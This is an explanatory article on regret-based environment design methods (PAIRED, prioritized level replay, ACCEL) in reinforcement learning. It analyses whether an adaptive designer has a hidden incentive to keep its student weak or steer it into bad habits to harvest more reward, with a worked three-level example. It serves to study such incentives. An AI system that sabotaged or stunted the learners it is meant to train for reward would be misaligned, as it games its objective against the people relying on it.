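# Environment-designer incentives in unsupervised environment design and regret-based curricula

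## How PAIRED, prioritized level replay and ACCEL choose tasks

Unsupervised environment design is a family of reinforcement learning methods in which an automated procedure, instead of a human engineer, chooses an agent's training tasks. The tasks change as the agent improves, forming a curriculum that nobody wrote in advance. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and proposed an algorithm for it, PAIRED. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL followed within two years. All three are still reference points. For example, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) chose prioritized level replay for their main analysis in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* partly because it is so widely used.

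In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually simulated, and learns from rewards. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy, which in these systems is a neural network, maps observations to actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt (an episode), with later rewards counting slightly less. Training changes the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely. The agents discussed here also have a critic, which is trained to predict the return from the current situation, and some methods use the critic's errors to choose tasks.

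Agents trained this way often fail when the environment differs slightly from the one they practised in. An obvious remedy is domain randomization, which draws the details of each training task at random. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) gives an example of its limits. An agent trained on randomly scattered blocks could not find the goal in a plain layout of four rooms. Scattered blocks rarely line up into a wall, so the agent had hardly ever needed to walk around one.

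### Levels, students and regret

Dennis and colleagues start from an underspecified environment, a simulator with some parameters left open. Their main example is a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. Walls fill the border, which leaves 169 free cells, and the open parameters are the positions of the agent's start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. A *level* is one fully specified task, here a maze with all of these positions set.

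The *student* is the agent in training. It sees only a 5 by 5 patch of cells and the direction it faces, so it has to explore. It receives no reward until it reaches the goal, when it receives 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), where M is the number of steps it took and T is the maximum allowed. With T at 250, the reward is 0.91 for arriving on step 25 and 0.55 for arriving on step 125.

The *designer* is whatever chooses or builds the levels. Dennis and colleagues formally define it as any function that takes the student's policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomization fits this definition because it returns the same uniform distribution for every student. A neural network that draws mazes and a few lines of code that sort a list of levels also fit.

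*Regret* measures how much better the student could have done on a level:

Regret = (best achievable return on the level) − (student's return on the level)

In a maze whose shortest route is 25 steps long, the best achievable return is 0.91, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A student that takes the shortest route has zero regret, one that reaches the goal on step 125 has a regret of 0.36, and one that never reaches it has a regret of 0.91.

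The scheme breaks without the subtraction. A designer whose reward is simply the negative of the student's return (a minimax adversary) gets its highest reward by walling in the goal, because the student then scores zero, the lowest return a maze can give. Such a maze teaches the student nothing, since no action leads to a better result than any other. Dennis and colleagues saw the same failure when they let a minimax designer apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They gradually raised the cap on its strength over 300 training iterations, and once the designer had full strength, the student's reward dropped to zero and stayed there. Under regret, the designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because the best achievable return is also zero.

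### PAIRED

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has in practice. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, call the computation intractable for many complex tasks, so the methods in use all approximate it. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) does this with three neural networks that all start from random weights: the student (called the protagonist in the PAIRED paper), the designer (called the adversary), and the *antagonist*, a second maze-running agent whose score is used in place of the best possible score.

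One round of training goes as follows. The designer builds a maze one object at a time. On its first move it places the agent, on its second the goal, and on each of the next 50 moves a wall block. If it puts a block on top of something already there, nothing happens, so it can end up with fewer than 50. The student and the antagonist then each play the finished maze several times. PAIRED computes the *relative regret*, which is the antagonist's return minus the student's. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best run and the student's average run:

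Relative regret ≈ (antagonist's highest return) − (student's mean return)

This number is the designer's reward for the maze and, in the published algorithm, the antagonist's reward too. The student's reward is the negative of this number. All three networks then update, and the designer starts again on an empty grid.

When the antagonist is weak, the estimate can fall well below the true regret. Comparing the antagonist's maximum return with the student's mean return pushes the estimate up. Even if the two are equally skilled, relative regret will be positive on average when their results vary from run to run, because the best of several runs beats the typical run. The best-performing versions also replaced negative values with zero, so the designer was not penalized for a maze on which the student outplayed the antagonist.

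The experiments differ from the published algorithm in how the two players are rewarded. Dennis and colleagues tried training the players on relative regret and also on the ordinary maze reward, while the designer received relative regret in both cases. The ordinary reward led to more complex mazes and behaviour. They thought this was probably because relative regret is noisy and a player cannot see why the other's score changed. They used players trained on regret for the tests on unfamiliar mazes.

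PAIRED's designer observes only an image of the unfinished maze, the current time step and a vector of 50 random numbers, which is drawn afresh for each maze so that the designer does not keep building the same one. It has no access to the student's weights, path through the last maze or past scores. The formal definition makes a designer a function of the student's policy, but information about the student reaches PAIRED's designer only through the reward, which is used to adjust its weights slightly after each batch of mazes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that this makes the designer slow to follow changes in the student. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, instead give their designer a representation of the student's policy,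 which they derive from a set of evaluation environments.

In the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED produced a curriculum of mazes that began with few blocks and short routes and grew more complex as the two players improved. On two hard hand-made mazes that the students had never seen, PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Students trained by a minimax designer succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained by domain randomization never succeeded on either. The percentages are rough because they come from five random seeds with ten trials each.

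The designer's results also depend on how it builds mazes. In an alternative version, it went through the grid cell by cell, choosing what to put in each one. The routes that students learned to solve then averaged about 2 steps, against about 15 in the version described above. Dennis and colleagues suspected that an untrained designer working this way produces mostly impossible mazes. Neither player can score on those, so the relative regret is zero and the designer has nothing to learn from.

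### Prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay has no trained designer. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) assumes only a black-box generator that returns a level when given an identifier, such as a random seed. The algorithm can choose which previously seen levels the student replays, but not what a level contains.

For each level seen so far, the algorithm stores the score from the most recent play and when in training that play took place. At the start of every episode, a weighted coin flip decides whether the student gets a new level from the generator or a stored one. After the student plays, the algorithm records the level's new score and time, and the student learns from the episode.

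Two considerations settle which old level comes back:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

The first term favours levels with high scores, using only their rank order. In the simplest setting a level's weight is one divided by its rank, so in a store of three levels the top one has a 55% chance of being chosen, the second 27% and the third 18%. Sampling in proportion to the raw scores and always taking the top level both tended to work worse. The second term favours levels that have gone unplayed for a long time, because a stored score describes the student as it was when it last played that level and becomes less informative as time passes. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two terms. In their recent experiments on physics puzzles, Obando-Ceron and colleagues used ρ = 0.3, a store of 4,000 levels and an even chance of playing a new or a stored level.

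Prioritized level replay originally scored each level by the average size of the critic's error over the episode, whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted, rather than by regret. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel presented this score as an estimate of how much the student could still learn from a level. They hypothesized that, in tasks with sparse rewards, ranking levels by error would keep the student near the limit of its ability. They reasoned that the student's results are erratic at that limit, so the critic predicts them badly, while on a hopeless level the student fails reliably and the critic soon predicts this well.

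### The robust version

A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues placed prioritized level replay and PAIRED in one framework, where a generator makes levels and a curator picks among existing ones. PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator, while prioritized level replay has a random generator and a curator. The curator can also choose levels with high regret, as PAIRED's designer does, and they made two changes so that it would.

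"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" replaced prioritized level replay's critic-error score with estimates of regret. One estimate compares the student's best return so far on a level with its critic's current prediction. In this robust version, the student also learns only from replayed levels. It still plays each new level so that the algorithm can score it and decide whether to store it.

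The argument for discarding training data from random levels is that these levels pull the student towards habits that suit unstructured tasks. A theorem about the equilibrium of the underlying game supports this, and so do the experiments. On a car-racing task where new and replayed levels were equally likely, the robust version made half as many updates as the original and still drove significantly better on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks. In the maze, Jiang and colleagues found that both versions outperformed PAIRED well before 250 million training steps, even when PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

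Not everyone has adopted the second change. Under the default settings that Obando-Ceron and colleagues list for prioritized level replay, the agent still learns from new levels. Two papers that report results for "PLR" may therefore describe different training processes.

### ACCEL

A curator can only pick from what its generator supplies, and a random generator rarely produces a long, winding maze. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, dealt with this by changing the levels already in the store. Their algorithm is ACCEL, for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It keeps the random generator and the coin flip of the robust version, and whenever the coin calls for an old level it runs a short loop:

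1. Replay: the student plays a stored level and learns from it.
2. Edit: the algorithm makes a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing wall blocks or moving the goal.
3. Score: the student plays the edited copy without learning from it, and the algorithm estimates the regret on both levels.
4. Keep: a level goes into the store, or stays there, if its score is high enough.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms. It added a few blocks to rooms that the student still found difficult, kept the harder copies, and edited those in turn. After many rounds, the store held intricate mazes that a single random draw was unlikely to produce. The method explicitly assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. This must sometimes fail, because one extra block can seal off the goal, and the scoring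 step is meant to catch such cases. On held-out mazes, ACCEL's students had a nearly perfect aggregate success rate, while those trained with the robust replay method stayed below 80%.

ACCEL's level edits are random, and nothing in the loop learns to make better ones. The published pseudocode includes an optional step for training the editor, but the experiments relied mainly on simple random changes.

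### A ranking rule in place of a trained designer

Obando-Ceron and colleagues write the general scheme as two coupled updates. The student's weights *w* change with the data *D* it has just collected, and the distribution over levels *p* changes with the record *H* of how the student has done:

w(k+1) = U(w(k); D(k))

p(k+1) = C(p(k), H(k+1))

In prioritized level replay, its robust version and ACCEL, the function C is a fixed rule that a programmer wrote before training began. The stored scores and the choice of levels change throughout training, but C is not updated by reward or gradients. In PAIRED, a neural network produces the distribution over levels, and training moves its weights in whatever direction has recently brought more reward.

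| Method | What designs the levels | What pays | What carries over to the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | A trained network | The negative of the student's return | The designer's weights |
| PAIRED | A trained network | Relative regret | The designer's weights |
| Prioritized level replay | A random generator and a ranking rule | Nothing; the rule ranks levels by critic error | A score and a last-played time for each level |
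| Robust prioritized level replay | A random generator and a ranking rule | Nothing; the rule ranks levels by estimated regret | The same, for the highest-scoring levels |
| ACCEL | Random generation, random edits and a ranking rule | Nothing; the rule ranks levels by estimated regret | The same, including edited levels |

Mead and colleagues report that replay methods, which choose levels by fixed rules, have generally beaten trained designers so far. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the designer's learning problem: it makes dozens of moves and gets a single reward at the end, so it is hard to tell which wall earned the reward. They also expect the advantage to shrink. In larger environments a random generator almost never produces a useful level, and in their experiments there a trained designer did better. It built each level piece by piece as the student explored it, so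 its rewards arrived sooner and closer to the moves that produced them.

Regret is high when the student is weak. At the start of training, the student fails almost everywhere, so nearly every solvable maze has close to its maximum possible regret. As the student learns, regret on those mazes falls, and the designer has to find harder ones to get the same reward. If the student never improved, the designer could keep getting that reward from the same easy mazes indefinitely. This raises the question of whether the designer benefits from the student's weakness.

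## What it means for a designer to gain from a weak learner

A designer collects more regret from a student that stays weak, but it will not necessarily act to keep the student weak. For the reward to lead it to do so, its choice of levels must affect how weak the student is, and the resulting reward must influence its later choices. The first condition holds because the student learns from the levels the designer chooses. Whether the second holds depends on the details of the designer's training.

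### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, analysed this kind of situation for machine learning in general. Their main example is a news recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its readership so that clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. They call the change in readership an auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm caused.

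In environment design, the levels in one round change the student that the designer meets in the next. Unlike the recommender, which ought to leave its readers' tastes alone, the designer exists to change the student. Another of Krueger and colleagues' examples, a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision, is closer. When the system works, it makes its own predictions false, because the drivers brake. Similarly, a good designer finds mazes that the student cannot solve, the student learns to solve them, and the regret that rewarded the designer disappears.

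Krueger and colleagues separate three properties that the word "incentive" tends to run together:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase the learner's performance, such as its reward.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
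- It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

Whether a designer has a present incentive to keep its student weak depends on how its performance is measured. It has no such incentive if the measure is the *one-level reward*, which is the regret on a single level for the student as it is when it plays that level. PAIRED computes the regret on a maze before the student's weights change, so what the student learns from the maze can't affect the designer's reward for it. But if the measure is the *whole-training return*, the sum of all the designer's rewards over a training run, the designer has an incentive to keep the student weak whenever a weaker student would mean more regret in later rounds.

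Rewarding a designer for regret gives it an incentive to keep the student weak, but not every adversarial designer has this incentive. A minimax designer that can wall in the goal gets its maximum reward from every maze, however skilled the student is, so it would gain nothing by keeping the student weak.

Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm. A recommender might score higher if it changed its readership, but if it is trained only on the accuracy of its current prediction, it never receives credit for that change and the incentive stays hidden. A system may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another way of getting reward is easier. For example, a designer that could gain from a weak student might instead learn to build better mazes because that is easier.

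Behaviour is a poor guide to which incentives are revealed. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. A run in which the student learned well is therefore weak evidence that the designer could not gain from its failure. For PAIRED, the rule that updates the designer's weights is better evidence.

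### What the designer's update leaves out

Let w(t) stand for the student's weights at round t, and level(t) for the level it plays in that round. Training on the level produces new weights:

w(t+1) = F(w(t), level(t))

F covers everything that happens in the student's update, from playing the level to adjusting the network. It includes some randomness, because the student explores partly by chance. Write r(t) for the regret of a student with weights w(t) on level(t). The whole-training return is then

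G = r(0) + β r(1) + β² r(2) + …

The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts relative to the current one. At β = 0 only the current round counts, and at β = 1 all rounds count equally.

Now suppose that the designer is a network that chooses each level with some probability π(level), and that training is meant to increase the average value of G. Policy-gradient methods do this by trying out levels and making a level more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The gradient is the average, over many training runs, of

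Σ β^t × ∇ log π(level(t)) × [ r(t) + β r(t+1) + β² r(t+2) + … ]

with the sum taken over all rounds t. The term ∇ log π(level(t)) is the direction in which to move the designer's weights to make that level more likely. The bracket determines how far to move them. Regret from before round t does not appear in the bracket, because a level cannot change what has already happened and those terms average out to zero.

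Each level gets credit for its own regret, r(t), and for all later regret. Most of the later regret is unrelated to the level, but over enough runs the unrelated part averages out, leaving the difference that choosing this level made to later rewards. In PAIRED, the designer does not see earlier mazes, so a level can make such a difference only by changing the student or the antagonist. Leaving the antagonist aside for now, the later terms reward the designer only for its effect on the student's weights. They would make a level more likely if it left the student weak or with a fault that later levels could exploit.

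PAIRED's update keeps only the first term in the bracket. It also has no factor β^t in front, so every round counts equally:

Σ ∇ log π(level(t)) × r(t)

In the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues published, the designer's only reward is the regret on the maze it has just built, computed from the current student and antagonist. Because this reward leaves out regret on later mazes, the update gives the designer no incentive to keep the student weak or to reshape it.

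### Why the discount factor of 0.995 does not change this

Dennis and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.995 for all their agents, including the designer. The discount applies between moves within one maze, so it doesn't show that the designer's training takes later mazes into account. The designer makes 52 moves and gets its reward at the end, so its first move receives credit for 0.995⁵¹, or about 77%, of the regret.

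Credit could leak from one maze to another through the designer's critic, a second network with the same architecture that predicts the reward from the unfinished maze. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the critic's predictions to pass credit backwards from each step to the one before. If the code treated the empty grid at the start of maze 101 as the step after the last wall of maze 100, it would credit the moves that built maze 100 with some of the expected regret on maze 101.

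PPO code normally prevents this at the end of an episode. In the annotated implementation *Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE)*, the program works backwards through the recorded steps and computes a multiplier for each one, which is 0 if the episode ended there and 1 if it continued. It then applies the multiplier to the two values it carries back from the following step, which are the critic's prediction and the running total of how far results have exceeded predictions. Public code for PAIRED ends the designer's episode as soon as the maze is complete, so the multiplier is 0 where one maze ends and the next begins.

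Without that zero, the discount factor alone would leave the next maze's regret at 0.995^52, or about 77%, of its full value. The designer would then have a long-run objective, although probably a hard one to learn from. Its critic's only input is the maze under construction, so from an empty grid it would make the same prediction whether the student was weak or strong.

The way PAIRED collects data gives some further protection. Thirty parallel workers gather the episodes for each update, and the student's weights should be the same throughout that batch. If earlier mazes have left the student generally weak, regret is high across the whole batch, so no maze gains an advantage over the others. Setting a discount to zero does not always protect as well. Krueger and colleagues found that one simple learner with a zero discount still sometimes acted on a long-run incentive, because its current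 action tended to match its previous one and so got credit for the previous action's effects. Comparing mazes within one batch, against one student, should be less prone to that error.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, PAIRED's whole-training return contains an incentive to keep the student weak, but that incentive is hidden from the designer. They stress that a learner's behavior depends on the learning algorithm as well as the performance measure. In PAIRED, for example, assigning credit further back in training could give the designer an incentive to stunt its student, even with the reward unchanged.

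### An example with three levels

A constructed example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that an untrained student can play any of three levels:

- Level T teaches. It has a regret of 0.9, but after one round on it the student has learned so much that regret is 0.1 on every level from then on.
- Level S stalls the student. It has a regret of 0.8 and teaches nothing, so it pays 0.8 again in the next round and every round after that.
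- Level C instils a bad habit. It has a regret of only 0.2, but the habit lets the designer collect 1.0 in every later round.

The numbers are invented, but levels like these are easy to imagine. S could be a maze whose shortest route takes about 56 steps and whose goal the student never happens to reach. Every attempt scores zero under the ordinary maze reward, so training has no success to reinforce. C could be a set of easy mazes with the goal always on the left, which teach the student to search on the left even when the goal is on the right.

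A designer trained on the one-level reward picks T, because T gives the highest reward in the first round, 0.9. Over ten rounds, the designer receives 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, the lowest total of the three choices. It would have received 8.0 by choosing S throughout, or 0.2 + 9 × 1.0 = 9.2 by starting with C.

How much weight must the future carry before the choice changes? Suppose that one option gives up an amount c now and gains an amount g in every later round. In an endless run, the later gains add up to g × β/(1 − β), which is more than c when

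β > c / (c + g)

Choosing S over T gives up 0.1 now and gains 0.7 in each later round, so S is better when β is above 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. Choosing C over S gives up 0.6 now and gains 0.2 in each later round, so C is better when β is above 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

| First level | Regret now | Regret in each later round | Total over ten rounds | Best choice in an endless run when β is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
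| T | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | below 0.125 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.0 | between 0.125 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 | above 0.75 |

A designer would favour S even if the next round counted for only a fifth as much as the current one. If PAIRED's discount carried over from one maze to the next, it would be about 0.77 per maze, just enough to make C the best choice.

The incentive fades towards the end of a run of known length, because there are fewer later rounds to profit from. With only T and S available, the best plan for ten rounds is to play S nine times and then T, for a total of 8.1. In the last round, the same level maximizes both the one-level reward and the whole-training return, because no rounds follow.

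### The assumptions behind the result

The case for S relies heavily on the assumption that no difficult levels remain after T. Suppose instead that after T the designer can always find a new level with regret x. S then gains only 0.8 − x over T in each later round, and its threshold becomes 0.1/(0.9 − x). That is 0.25 if new levels have regret 0.5, and 0.5 if they have regret 0.7. Once their regret is 0.8 or more, S is not better at any discount factor, because the designer loses nothing by teaching the student. The incentive to hold a student back is therefore strongest where the supply of hard but solvable levels is limited. The maze grid has such a limit, although a student may never get near it in practice.

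The conclusion also depends on the student learning nothing from S, however often the student plays it, but this assumption can be considerably wrong before the conclusion changes. If the student has a one in ten chance per round of learning as much from S as it would from T, the expected total over ten rounds falls from 8.0 to about 5.6, which is still about three times the total from T.

With no discounting, C gives up 0.6 in its own round and then gains 0.2 a round over S, so the habit is worth instilling only if it lasts more than three rounds. During that time the student keeps training on levels where the habit makes it fail. If the student occasionally succeeds on them by accident, ordinary training will tend to remove the habit. C is more plausible where rewards are sparse, because a student that never reaches the goal gets little information about what it is doing wrong.

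The example also uses true regret, while PAIRED rewards the designer with the antagonist's score minus the student's. Under PAIRED, S would keep earning the designer a reward only as long as the antagonist could solve it. The designer's long-run incentive therefore depends on the gap between the two learners, and it could gain from a level that taught the antagonist something and the student nothing. Since both players train on the same mazes, they would have to learn different things from the same experience. This can happen because they start from different random weights and explore independently.

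Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the effects of each level are known. This assumption is harmless when asking whether the incentive is present, but a designer can learn to act on the incentive only if those effects are detectable in the data. The student's weakness at any point results from thousands of earlier mazes, and any one of them makes little difference. A designer trained on the whole-training return would have to detect that small contribution amid a lot of noise, which would probably require training many students. Even where an algorithm reveals the incentive, a designer may need more experience than anyone is willing to fund.

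### Holding back and steering

Choosing either S or C raises the designer's total reward at the student's expense. Choosing S is *holding back*, which means picking a level because the student will not learn from it. The designer is *steering* when it chooses C, because it picks that level for how training on it will affect the student's later behaviour.

Steering the student is harder for a designer than holding it back. To hold the student back, the designer only has to find levels that keep giving high reward, and a repeated reward is easy to detect. To steer, it has to connect a level that gives low reward now with higher rewards on other levels later, after the student has changed. In the example, steering requires a larger sacrifice, 0.6 against 0.1, and so has a higher threshold for β. The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, but the general pattern should be common, since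 a level that builds a habit must be one the student can learn from, and such a level will often have low regret by the time the habit is established.

Holding back and steering would also have different effects on the student's overall performance. A student that has been successfully held back performs poorly in general, but a steered student need not. The designer chooses which levels to play, so it needs only one kind of level on which the student reliably fails. For example, a student that always searches on the left could become very good at mazes with the goal on that side, and its average score on a mixed set of test mazes could rise along with the designer's reward.

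Steering does not have to harm the student either. A human teacher who sets dull exercises because they make a later topic easier is steering in this sense. Whether steering helps or harms the student depends on what the designer is later rewarded for. If the reward is regret, the designer gains by steering the student towards behaviour that fails.

### Weakening a student without an incentive to do so

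A designer can leave a student weak even though its training did not reward that effect. If the regret of S is 0.95 instead of 0.8 and the rest of the example is unchanged, a designer trained on the one-level reward picks S in every round, because 0.95 is more than 0.9, and the student never learns anything. A designer trained on the whole-training return with β = 0.5 also picks S in every round, so the two training records are identical. The student's failure to learn is a reason for the choice only for the second designer, because only its return includes later regret.

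Changing what the student learns from S would distinguish the two designers. Suppose S still has a regret of 0.95 but teaches as much as T. The designer with the one-level reward would still choose S first, because its regret when played is unchanged. For the designer with β = 0.5, S would be worth 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 in an endless run, against 1.2 for C, so that designer would switch to C. An incentive to hold back or steer the student makes the designer's choice depend on what the level does to the student, so if the choice stays the same when that effect changes, the effect was incidental.

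The same reasoning applies when a designer exploits a weakness the student already has. If the student is bad at right turns, PAIRED's update will favour mazes full of right turns, whether the weakness came from earlier mazes or from the student's random starting weights. This can look like deliberate sabotage when the student does not improve. On Jiang and colleagues' car-racing task, for example, PAIRED's student fell behind its antagonist, but the one-level reward is enough to make a designer exploit such a gap.

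Selection is another possibility, and it needs no trained designer. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL rank levels by fixed rules, so they have no designer that learns, and an incentive can be neither revealed to one nor hidden from it. But a store that keeps the levels with the highest regret will tend to lose T, whose regret collapses after one round, and keep S, whose regret does not. The store can fill up with levels that teach nothing, even though no component has adapted to produce this result.

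People can also apply selection when choosing which training runs to build on. Dennis and colleagues chose settings for their tests on unfamiliar mazes by first keeping those with the highest designer reward, reasoning that these runs had best achieved the objective. A setting that happened to keep the student well behind the antagonist would score well, even if no update to the designer had rewarded keeping the student behind. They then tried a limited number of the remaining settings on separate validation mazes, which would count against a setting that produced weak students. For the experiments on maze complexity, they avoided the problem by choosing the settings whose students solved the longest routes in the last fifth of training. The risk is greater when selection is automatic and repeated. Krueger and colleagues showed in small experiments that such an outer loop can reveal an incentive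 that the learner inside it would otherwise have ignored.

A student may also stay weak for reasons that have little to do with the choice of levels, such as a badly chosen learning rate or a network that is too small. Training the same student on random levels can check for this, because such a failure should appear there as well.

Hiding an incentive therefore gives less protection than it may seem to. Krueger and colleagues note that the behaviour can still occur incidentally, and that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Likewise, PAIRED's update neither rewards the designer for weakening the student nor penalises it for doing so, so the designer loses nothing if it stops building some kind of maze and the student forgets how to solve it.

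PAIRED's designer also gains nothing from the student's progress. Dennis and colleagues write that minimax adversaries "have no incentive to guide the learning progress of the agent", and in this sense PAIRED's designer has none either. The student improves after PAIRED has computed the reward, and if that improvement affects the designer's later rewards, it will usually lower them. When PAIRED teaches well, it does so as a side effect, because the maze with the most regret now is also one from which the student can learn. That coincidence has to come from how regret varies between levels.

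## The argument that a designer paid in regret must teach

PAIRED's designer earns nothing for the student's progress, but Dennis and colleagues argue that maximizing regret will lead it to teach anyway. Their argument has five steps:

1. An impossible level has zero regret, so the designer earns nothing by building one.
2. Of all the levels that the student fails, the easiest has the highest regret.
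3. A student that trains on a level learns to solve it.
4. Regret on that level then disappears, so the designer has to find a harder one.
5. If this process settles into an equilibrium, the student's worst regret on any level is as small as any policy could make it.

### Impossible levels pay nothing

The first step holds for PAIRED's estimate as well as for true regret, because the antagonist can't reach a walled-in goal either. But the designer also gets zero reward for a solvable maze that neither player can solve yet, and for one that both reliably solve by the shortest route. An impossible maze is therefore a bad choice only if the designer has already found a maze that gives a positive reward. If every maze it builds gives zero reward, it gets no learning signal, which Dennis and colleagues suspected had happened to the designer that filled the grid cell by cell. The designer also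 loses nothing by walling in the goal once the student has mastered every maze.

### The easiest level that the student fails

Jaques and Dennis explain the second step with an extreme case, in which the antagonist is perfect and the student scores zero on everything. Regret on a maze is then the antagonist's score, which is higher when the route is shorter. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), where M is the number of steps taken and T is 250, so a 20-step maze gives the designer 0.928 and a 100-step maze gives it 0.64. The designer should start with short mazes and move to slightly longer ones as the student masters them. Dennis and colleagues liken this to the "zone of proximal development", psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but could do with help.

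This ordering depends on the bonus for speed. If reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 however long it took, the designer would receive 1 for either maze and could start with the hardest solvable one without losing reward. Discounting also acts as a speed bonus. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, a flat reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 after 20 steps and 0.61 after 100. But if the environment gave enough extra reward for difficult tasks, the order would reverse, and the designer would receive the most for the hardest level that the antagonist could solve.

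A real antagonist is also far from perfect. Early in training it can solve only short mazes, which gives the designer another reason to build them, even without a speed bonus. But the designer's reward then depends on how the antagonist is learning. A conference referee for Dennis and colleagues' paper saw little reason to expect the antagonist to be better than the student, and complained that the paper did not characterize how the two learn together.

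A further problem appears when the student begins to succeed. Suppose that it reaches the goal by the shortest route with probability p and otherwise fails. Then

Regret = (1 − p) × (best achievable return)

On the 20-step maze, regret falls below 0.64 once the student's success rate p exceeds 31%, and a 100-step maze that the student always fails then gives higher regret. If the designer can also build a 30-step maze that the student always fails, with a regret of 0.892, it should switch to that maze once p reaches just 4%. For mazes of a given length, regret is highest when the student never succeeds, but if reward comes only at the goal, such a student has almost nothing to learn from.

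In practice the designer changes slowly and keeps building a mixture of mazes, so the student will probably get more practice than this calculation implies. Still, the level with the most regret can differ from the level the student would learn most from. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection. High regret shows how much a student could improve on a level, but training on that level may not produce the improvement.

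### If the student does not learn

Jaques and Dennis write that once the student learns to solve each environment, the designer "must move on". If the student never learns to solve the 20-step maze, the designer has no reason to move on. Its reward for that maze stays at 0.928, and every longer maze gives a lower reward because of the speed bonus. The same bonus that made the curriculum start with easy mazes therefore keeps it at 20 steps.

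PAIRED has a partial safeguard against this. The antagonist has the same kind of network as the student and trains on the same mazes, so if the antagonist can solve a maze, a learner like the student can learn to solve it. The designer gets no reward for a maze that neither can learn. But the antagonist's success shows only that learning is possible. If the antagonist finds the goal by luck early on and the student does not, the antagonist's success keeps the designer's reward high without helping the student find the goal. On some levels, moreover, no amount of training can remove all of the regret.

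The student's reward can make learning harder. In the published algorithm, the student receives its own score minus the antagonist's, which is usually negative. Dennis and colleagues worried that subtracting the whole penalty when the student reached the goal would in effect punish it for getting there. In their experiments with regret-trained players, they instead spread the penalty over the episode, subtracting the other player's best score divided by T, the maximum episode length, at each step. If the antagonist's best score is 0.91, a student that finishes on step 125 loses only half of that, 0.455, and ends with a total of about 0.10. A student that never reaches the goal ends with −0.91.

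### Whether the next level is harder

If the student does learn, the designer needs a different maze, but not necessarily a harder one. A student might master mazes with the goal on the left, forget them while practising mazes with the goal on the right, and then need to learn the first kind again. The designer could alternate between the two indefinitely, earning high regret from 20-step mazes, and the curriculum would never advance.

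The mazes get harder only if the student retains what it learns and can apply it to similar mazes. A few lessons then remove the regret from most 20-step mazes at once, and the designer has to look for mazes with longer routes. The designer must also be able to find them, which is hard when useful mazes are rare.

The designer has no incentive to speed this up. If the student fails only mazes that take 100 steps or more, the designer's reward for a maze is at most 0.64, about a third less than the maximum at the 20-step stage.

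### What the equilibrium theorems prove

The fifth step is about where this process might end. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Theorem 2 of Dennis and colleagues assumes that the student, antagonist and designer are in a Nash equilibrium, and that the designer and antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together. Under these assumptions, the student has a *minimax regret* policy, meaning one whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible.

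The proof treats the designer and antagonist as one team, whose plan *d* consists of a level and an antagonist policy. Let R(s, d) be the relative regret when the student has policy *s*, and let W(s) be the most that any plan can get from that student. Because the team can choose the best policy for any level, W(s) is the student's worst true regret. If s* and d* are the equilibrium choices, then for any other student policy s,

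W(s*) = R(s*, d*) ≤ R(s, d*) ≤ W(s)

The equality holds because the team is already using its best plan against s*. The first inequality holds because the student cannot lower its regret by switching to s, and the second because W(s) is by definition the highest regret any plan could produce. So no policy has a lower worst regret than s*.

Theorem 10 drops the assumption that the designer and antagonist respond together. It states that in any Nash equilibrium the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could always make relative regret zero by copying the antagonist, so relative regret cannot be positive at equilibrium. If the antagonist did better on some level, the designer could earn more by switching to that level, which cannot happen at equilibrium.

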